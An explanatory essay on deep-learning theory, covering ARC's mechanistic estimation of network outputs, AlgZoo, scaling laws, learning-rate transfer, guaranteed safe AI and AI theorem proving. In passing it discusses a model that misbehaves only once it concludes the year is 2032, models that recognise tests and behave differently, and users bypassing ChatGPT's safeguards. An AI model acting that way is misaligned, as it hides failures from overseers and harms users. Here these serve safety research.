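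A mechanistic estimate is easy for a one-step model. The average of w·φ(x) is w times the average of φ(x), so the average features are enough for any choice of weights. This fails when the model applies a ReLU to a learned sum. If the sum z is equally likely to be 1 or −1, its average is 0, but the average of ReLU(z) is 1/2. The average of z doesn't determine the average of ReLU(z), so an estimator has to track more about the distribution of z.

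### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network architecture has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. Sampling here means averaging the network's output over N random inputs, which gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by N. The estimator may use an explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, but it doesn't have to be human-readable.

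As stated, this is trivially true, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts. The estimator receives a random value of the first part and has to estimate the average output over the second. A short explanation cannot list the answers for every value of the first part, so it has to include something about how the network works.

The argument for the conjecture is that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits, a crude analysis predicts an average output of 0.5, and the true average is 0.49. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same bits, which makes their outputs correlated. If the explanation includes this correlation, the estimator can correct for it without running the circuit. Another is that only the first 10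 bits matter and the circuit happens to output 1 on slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. If the explanation includes which bits matter, the estimator can check those combinations directly.

This makes the conjecture plausible but is far from a proof. The conjecture is not yet a precise mathematical statement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The evidence for it consists of special cases. By 2025, for example, ARC had an estimator that competes with sampling at finding the probability that a random point satisfies a list of random linear conditions.

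Even if a good explanation always exists, someone has to find it. A more practical version of the conjecture adds a second algorithm that tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as it goes, using no more computation than training does. ARC's reason for tracking training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC accepts that if training could produce weights scrambled like this, analyzing the finished network would not help.

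### Cumulant propagation

The most developed mechanistic estimator is for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a fully connected network over Gaussian inputs without running the network. Their estimate is for one particular network with known weights, whereas most theory of random networks averages over the weights.

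The method tracks the distribution of the units' values through the network and summarises it with numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how three values vary together beyond what their pairwise covariances account for, and so on. For a normal (bell-curve) distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero.

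Take a network 256 units wide. The inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The first weight matrix turns them into 256 weighted sums, and the rules for sums are exact. If the values have means μ and covariance table C, then after multiplication by W they have

means Wμ and covariances WCWᵀ

With the usual random weights, each sum has a variance of about 2.

A ReLU comes next. If a sum has a bell-curve distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, its average after the ReLU is s/√(2π), or about 0.56 here. Covariances need a series. For two sums with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the covariance after the ReLU is

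ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …

In a wide random network, ρ is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width. For n = 256, the first term is about 0.016 and the second about 0.0003, so the series can stop early. But a unit's correlation with itself is 1 at any width, so the later terms matter for its variance. The method calculates such cases separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this refinement and a related one, the error no longer shrank as the network became wider.

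Multiplying by the second matrix again produces weighted sums. The mean of each new sum is typically about 0.8 above or below zero, with the sign depending on the particular weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the calculation ends here and its answer is exact.

The method becomes approximate at the second ReLU, because the sums entering it no longer have an exact bell-curve distribution. They come close, since each adds up 256 nearly unrelated values, and their third- and higher-order cumulants measure the difference. The method therefore passes these cumulants through each layer too, up to some maximum order K, and ignores the rest. Raising K improves accuracy but requires more computation. At width 256, the table of second-order cumulants has about 65,000 entries, the third-order table 17 million and the fourth-order table 4 billion. When K is at least 3, storing the largest table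 more compactly reduces computation by a factor of about n, the network's width.

### The theorem and the experiments

To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of roughly n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total. Wu and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, their method needs only

n/ε²

operations as n grows, up to a constant factor. The theorem requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It also requires σ to be a polynomial, which excludes ReLUs, though the authors expect to be able to remove this condition. The error is an average over random weights, so a particular network can do worse.

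The constant factor depends on the number of hidden layers L, in a way that Wu and colleagues could not fully analyse. They conjecture that the squared error is at most about

(L/n)ᴷ

times a constant that depends only on K, in units where N random samples have an error of 1/N. Leaving out the constant, tracking third-order cumulants in a network of width 256 would be as good as 262,144 samples with 4 hidden layers, but only as good as 512 samples with 32. If the depth grows in proportion to the width, L/n stays the same and making the network larger doesn't help.

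Experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 showed the same dependence on depth. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions of the method had an error about 1,000 times lower than sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower in networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers, the method became worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has optimised it for real hardware.

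In late May 2026, ARC opened a public contest to improve on these results, saying that its methods "break down as the depth grows". ARC allowed any method, though it strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic. The warm-up used networks with 8 layers, and the first phase used networks with 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

One published entry for that phase, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), runs every network on the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs, so it is not mechanistic in ARC's sense. Its score, which combines error and computation, was 4.2 times better than that of ordinary random sampling. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports that in the second phase, on networks with 16 layers of width 1,024, a mixture of three parts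 covariance propagation to one part sampling did better than either method alone.

So at these depths, running the network still provides information that the known mechanistic methods miss. But the published entries may not be the best ones. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites a count in which 864 of 1,405 graded submissions scored better than one published entry. Almost none of the 864 came with a description.

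It is also unknown whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for narrow networks or random recurrent networks. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder because they apply the same weights at every step, so structure can arise by chance that would be very unlikely if each layer had its own random weights.

### Estimating rare failures

Sampling works worst for very rare events. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. If only one random test input in a trillion leads the model to that conclusion, a billion tests will probably all go well, but the failure could still become common once the model is in use.

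Analyzing the network's structure could in principle find the failure without triggering it. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, far too low to measure by sampling. But someone who knows the conditions and that they are independent can estimate each probability separately with a few million samples and multiply the results.

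Wu and colleagues tested their method on rare events in random networks with four hidden layers. To define these events, they replaced the last ReLU with a switch that turns on only when its input exceeds 3. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many samples, events rarer than about 1 in 5,700 usually don't occur, and guessing a probability of zero is more accurate than sampling. Their mechanistic estimates had a typical error below 30% even for events with a probability of about two in a million, which is 100 times rarer.

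Results for trained networks are weaker. Hilton and Gabriel Wu had earlier studied transformers with one to four layers that had learned to predict text. They estimated the probability that a model's top prediction would be one particular token, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and allowed each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Their best method based on the network's internals split the final layer's values on each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, turning 100,000 inputs into 10 billion artificial cases. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which deliberately picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that choice. The comparison is only weak evidence about what deeper analysis could achieve, because the method analyzed only the last layer and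 assumed that the two parts were independent.

ARC's larger aim is to train networks on such estimates. Ordinary training cannot respond to a failure that never occurs in the training data, but gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate could still make that failure less likely. In a first trial, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one using only their estimate of the error. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

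### Trained networks and AlgZoo

Cumulant propagation ignores high-order cumulants, which is safe only when the weights are random. Training can make those cumulants important. Suppose four units carry independent random values of +1 or −1, and a fifth has learned to output their product. Any four of the five values are independent, so every cumulant that involves two, three or four different units is zero. The relationship first appears at the fifth order. A method that stops at the fourth would treat the five units as unrelated and predict that their product averages 0, when it is always 1.

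ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing explanations. The most studied ones are recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and have to say which position holds the second largest. At each step, the network updates its internal values h with the next number x:

new h = ReLU(Ah + bx)

where A and b are learned. After the last number, a third set of learned weights turns h into a score for each position.

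| Internal units | Numbers read | Weights | Accuracy | Conceivable on/off patterns | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 16 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 4,096 | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | About 10⁴⁸ | No |

The smallest network takes two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one. Its inputs form a plane, which its ReLUs divide into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for some positive a₀ and a₁. In four of the wedges, the network is right as long as the correct coefficient is larger. The other two contain the line where x₀ = x₁, so there a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, which leaves a sliver of wrong answers next to the line. The sliver covers about 1/13,000 of the directions in the plane, which matches the error rate ARC measured.

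ARC also asks whether such an explanation is complete, and to find out, it counts the bits of coincidence the explanation relies on. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights accounts for 14 bits, comparing a₀ with a₁ in four wedges for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22. Training plausibly had to supply at least this total of 40 bits to find these weights, so the explanation doesn't seem to be missing anything important. The explanation can also be used to build a perfect version of the network by hand. The first unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₀), the second computes ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and whichever is positive identifies the smaller number.

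Checking wedges one at a time quickly becomes impractical. Each extra number in the list adds another round of ReLUs, which multiplies the conceivable on/off patterns by 65,536 for a network with 16 units. Most of these patterns never occur, but ARC expects the number that do to grow exponentially with depth too. The checks would then soon outnumber the weights, and a list of them would no longer count as an explanation. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

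The network with 432 weights is too large for this, so ARC looked for meaningful features instead. Two of its 16 units together keep track of the largest number so far. Three others compute related quantities, such as the largest number so far excluding a particular recent one. ARC used this idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have dense connections that match nothing in the handmade version, and the errors in the approximate descriptions grow as the features become more complicated. ARC could say a good deal about how the trained network works, but could not deduce its 95.3% accuracy from this. It posed that deduction as an open challenge, with sampling as the standard to match.

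Later in 2026, Christiano wrote in *Returning to ARC* that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be "a huge milestone for us". A reader replied to the post that they had calculated the 432-weight network's accuracy from its weights. Their figure, 0.953019, matches a sampling estimate to all six decimal places. Sampling needs about 100 billion runs to reach that precision, so two independent calculations would be unlikely to agree so closely. We would expect such a match if the reader had sorted the errors in a set of samples by cause and then added them up again, which would describe the errors without predicting their number. The code is private, so the challenge is best regarded as unsolved.

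### Will these methods scale?

Christiano's case for the approach rests on two hypotheses. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. In mathematics and physics, people who find a surprising numerical pattern have nearly always explained it eventually, and Christiano sees no reason why neural networks should be different. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity. If gradient descent can find a network that plays chess, a similar search running alongside it might find why the network wins. Christiano gives the second hypothesis a less than even chance of being true, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

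The approach has some advantages over earlier attempts to explain networks. Estimates avoid the compounding worst-case errors that limit compact proofs. The explanations don't have to make sense to people, so their size is less of an obstacle. Progress is easy to measure by comparing an estimate's error with that of sampling, which makes the work suitable for automation. Christiano also thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

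There are serious reasons for doubt. The record of mathematics is weaker evidence than it seems, because the patterns mathematicians set out to explain were simple enough for people to notice. A network's behaviour may depend on millions of small regularities that nobody would notice individually. One of ARC's researchers also acknowledges that ARC has no non-trivial example of a structured network that it fully understands, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

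Language models add another problem, because cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for the text people type into a chatbot. ARC plans to learn the distribution from samples and use deductive analysis only on the network, because training might have shaped the network, but not the world, to do well in tests. It has done little concrete work on this so far.

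The 432-weight network, which is billions of times smaller than large language models, is the most direct evidence on the second bet, and so far it counts against the bet. Gradient descent found weights that solve the task, but despite substantial effort, ARC's researchers have not found an explanation good enough to predict how often the network gets the right answer.

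## Measured laws and the dispute over how much proof to expect

ARC's researchers cannot yet deduce the accuracy of a network with 432 weights, but engineers routinely predict the average loss of language models billions of times larger before training them. Their predictions come from laws fitted to measurements of smaller models. Simon and colleagues want to build a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, around laws of this kind. They base the idea on physics, where a simple equation relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas even though nobody can follow every molecule. Learning mechanics would likewise ignore individual weights and predict averages and totals, such as test loss.

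The theory's predictions should be numerical, follow from the equations of training, and be easy to check by experiment. The exact solutions for deep linear networks, the infinite-width limits and the edge of stability count as early pieces of it. Simon and colleagues expect the theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic ones. By contrast, a single handcrafted counterexample refutes a worst-case theorem.

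### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how loss falls as a power of some resource. For training data it has the form

loss = L∞ + A/P^α

where P is the number of training tokens, L∞ is the loss that no amount of data can remove, and A and α are constants fitted to experiments. Similar laws hold for the number of weights and the amount of computation. If α is 0.185, ten times as much data removes about 35% of the excess loss (the part above L∞), and halving it takes 42 times as much data.

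No theory can yet predict α across realistic settings. Theorists can calculate it for kernel machines from the kernel's eigenvalues, but that method needs fixed features. Many researchers suspect that scaling laws come from power laws in the data, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. This cannot be the whole explanation, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power-law scaling on artificial data without power laws, including random walks on graphs.

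For text, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived α from two measurable quantities. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). An estimate of this correlation from P tokens has an error of about 1/√P, which hides anything weaker. The longest distance at which the model can detect a correlation is therefore about

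n* = P^(1/(2β))

The other quantity is how much a longer context helps. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its minimum by about n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives an excess loss of P^(−γ/(2β)), so α = γ/(2β).

| Text | β | γ | Predicted α | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (AI-written short stories) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
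| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 | 136 times as much |

The predictions agreed well with the losses of small transformers that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on these texts. But the useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens and process more than 100,000 at a time. Small errors in α also greatly change the predicted data requirements. For WikiText, the stated uncertainty in α is ±0.025, so halving the excess loss could take from about 65 to about 390 times as much data.

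The derivation also assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel machines and shallow networks, which would need far too many examples as the context grows. So the theory assumes the advantage of depth rather than proving it, though experiments support it.

### Learning-rate transfer

Finding a good learning rate means training a model several times, which is too expensive for the largest models. Engineers want to tune the rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. This fails with ordinary settings because the best rate falls as the width grows.

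Each unit in a hidden layer of width n adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so most of the terms cancel, and weights of size 1/√n keep the sum near 1. Training updates do not cancel, because gradient descent pushes the sum in one direction. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by about the learning rate η per step, so the sum changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 at width 256 but 8 at width 8,192.

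Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation (μP), introduced in 2021, corrects this by setting η = η₀/n for these layers. It also scales down the output layer so that the features keep changing at any width. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the best η₀ stayed nearly constant as transformers grew wider. Engineers now use μP to train production-scale language models, according to the company Imbue's summary of Simon and colleagues.

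Theorists have proved only part of this. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer as the best learning rate converging to a fixed value above zero as the width goes to infinity. It proves that, in linear networks of any depth, transfer happens under μP and fails under standard settings. However, linear networks leave out σ, and engineers can't determine from an infinite-width result how narrow the test model can be.

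The usual explanation may also be wrong for most of training. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of language model training. After that, weight decay keeps the updates comparable across widths. On this account, μP acts mainly as a warm-up, an initial period of smaller steps, and engineers could largely replace it with a different warm-up schedule.

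Weight decay causes difficulties of its own. The number of weights in a network grows roughly as the square of its width, n², and developers usually increase the training data in proportion, so the number of steps also grows as n². If the decay per step stays the same, its total effect grows as n² too. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that the best learning rate then drifts downwards as width increases. Scaling the decay per step as 1/n² nearly removed the drift, but it changed how sharply the loss rose around the best rate, and no basic principle requires this correction. Engineers therefore have a useful rule and a proof for a simplified case, but there is still disagreement about why the rule works.

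### What an average leaves out

Neither law helps a user find out whether a model will do a particular thing. Suppose a harmful behaviour affects 100 tokens in one conversation in a million, and each conversation has 1,000 tokens. Even if the behaviour changed the loss on those tokens by 5 nats, the average loss would change by only 0.0000005 nats, far too little to notice in a fitted curve. Learning-rate transfer helps training go well regardless of what the model learns.

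Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They think learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

### Physics, data or behaviour

The case for a physics of learning starts from the fact that networks are easy to measure and experiments on them are easy to repeat. Different systems also often produce similar results. Two image generators with different architectures, for example, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If architectural details matter so little, a simple theory might cover many systems. Sceptics reply that able people have looked for such a theory for decades. Simon and colleagues answer that the networks worth explaining are recent and that major sciences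 usually took decades to develop. This is a fair reason to continue, but the practical results so far are modest. Even μP, the best example, follows from a calculation as short as the one above.

Other researchers think the missing part is a theory of data. In the experiment with random labels, whether the same network did well or no better than chance depended only on the labels, so an explanation of its success has to mention the data. The text exponents also support this view, since they come from statistics of the text. But if kernel machines learn much more slowly from the same text, as Cagnetta and colleagues expect, the data cannot be the whole explanation. Simon and colleagues conclude that the field needs both theories, which seems right.

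A more practical view is that behaviour is the right thing to study, because it is what helps or harms people. Testing needs no theory of weights and often finds real faults, but it can miss ones that matter. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

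### Rahimi and LeCun on alchemy

Some researchers think proofs were never the right test of a method. The best-known argument about this took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had won an award for a paper on random features, a fast way to approximate kernel machines. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said machine learning had "become alchemy". Synced (2017) reported the speech and the quarrel that followed. According to *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the speakers used the word to mean a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

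LeCun did take it as an insult, and also thought it was wrong. LeCun's main argument in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* was that engineers have almost always built things before theorists understood them. Computers, for instance, came before computer science. LeCun added that criticising a field because its theory lagged behind was dangerous, since the same attitude had led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years despite good evidence that they worked (quoted in *NIPS 2017 videos (if anybody is interested)*). *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from LeCun's analogy for researchers who use only methods they understand.

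Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less about proofs than this suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "math for math's sake won't help" and asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let people explain their methods to one another. He and several colleagues later proposed removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter (Live Science, *Google AI Expert*). Learning mechanics is close to what Rahimi asked for.

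LeCun's history is a strong argument against rejecting a method because nobody has proved that it works, but a weaker one for relying on it where failure would do serious harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Rahimi had similarly argued that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but that AI had become too important for it.

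### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most capable AI systems to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. If the verifier can do neither, they would accept an estimate of that limit, provided the estimate becomes reliable as the verifier uses more computation.

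The verifier does not always have to analyse a neural network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, describes a design with two controllers. A powerful controller, which can be a network, runs a system such as an electrical grid while a simpler backup stands by. A checker confirms that the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps ahead. If not, the backup takes over at once. The proof concerns the grid and the backup, so the network's depth does not affect it.

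If a network has to control the system by itself, a Lyapunov function can shorten the proof. This is a quantity, often similar to energy, that falls at every step. Suppose it is the distance of the grid's frequency from its target, and a verifier proves that each step reduces this distance by at least 10%. After 50 steps, the distance is then at most about 0.5% of what it was, and nobody has to analyse the 50 steps together. The hard parts are finding a suitable function and proving the claim about one step, which still involves every layer of the network.

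The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on this approach. The programme originally hoped to persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In late 2025 it cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were gaining the necessary skills anyway (ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025)). The £18 million for that work had gone to software tools for writing and checking proofs by May 2026, when Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out the revised plan. By then, timely international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where engineers have already proved important software correct. One example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks in tests, including one on a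 helicopter.

Critics object most strongly to the world model. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proving something about a model of the world does not prove it about the world itself. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, but could not prove that the lander would land safely. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that even a neural network with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. He also argues that anyone who uses a world model must still show that it matches reality.

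The defenders reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. A claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature, and a monitor can switch to a backup if the claim fails. This is a good answer where people understand the physics well. But only measurement can show that the limit holds in the real system, so the guarantee can be no stronger than that evidence.

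Specification is a harder problem. The defence recommends describing unsafe states in a particular setting instead of defining safety in general. This is feasible for a grid or a supply chain, so guaranteed safe AI could make some uses of advanced AI much safer. The defence concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety.

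### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers are divided over a similar question. Ambitious interpretability, like ARC's work on mechanistic estimates, aims for a full explanation of a network. Pragmatic interpretability uses partial knowledge of a network to solve particular problems. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has moved from the ambitious approach to the pragmatic one and now measures progress on test tasks chosen to resemble real safety problems.

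The team's leader, Neel Nanda, said that the hope of fully understanding models "hasn't really panned out". In an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees, but he thought interpretability had already produced useful safety tools. The 432-weight network supports his doubts about full understanding, because researchers have yet to explain even a network that small completely.

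A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could not have planned their work around its later applications. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the reliance on test tasks, because a method can do well on a task and still fail on the problem the task stands for. Without a deeper explanation, it may be hard to tell when that will happen. The pragmatic approach is the better bet for safety tools needed soon, but it no longer aims to provide guarantees, so it does not replace the ambitious approach for anyone who wants one.

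### AI systems that prove theorems

AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Many of these proofs come with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checked proof is useful for verification even if nobody understands it. Aaronson now assumes that a proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is evidence against it, although people may need years to understand it.

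This makes proofs much easier to find, but a proof about a network needs a precise statement to start from. Dickson argued that AI would help more with proving than with modelling and specification, where many of the hardest problems lie. The defenders of guaranteed safe AI expect AI assistants to help there too, for example by finding cases where a draft specification allows something unintended. People would still have to decide what they want to rule out. Ammann likewise expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must check carefully.

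The same limit applies to theories of learning. In April 2026 Simon and colleagues thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory. The autumn's proofs make their judgment less certain, but those proofs mostly answered questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly. Learning mechanics still lacks an agreed definition even of a feature learned by a network.

The statement also has to be true. No prover can show that a network never gives a particular answer if one input in a trillion produces it. A better prover might find that input, which would be useful, but the network would remain unsafe until someone changed it.

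Even a true statement may have no short proof. A computer could in principle check every prompt of ten tokens, but with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ such prompts. A shorter proof has to use some regularity in the network, and the networks built from 3-SAT puzzles suggest that this probably cannot always work. If every true claim that "no input makes this network output 1" had a short proof, then every logical formula that can never be true would have a short proof of that fact, which most complexity theorists believe is not the case.

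Trained networks are not designed to be hard to analyze, and many may have regularities that people have missed. AI systems could find these and turn them into proofs. But the work on compact proofs suggests that some of a network's accuracy depends on errors that cancel for no reason, in which case even a better prover would find no regularity to explain that part of the accuracy.

AI theorem-proving is likely to help most where engineers can change what they want to verify. An AI system writing a firewall can restructure the program until it finds a version with a manageable proof. Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though image classifiers trained this way are much less accurate. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and people would still rely on networks without short proofs for those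 tasks.
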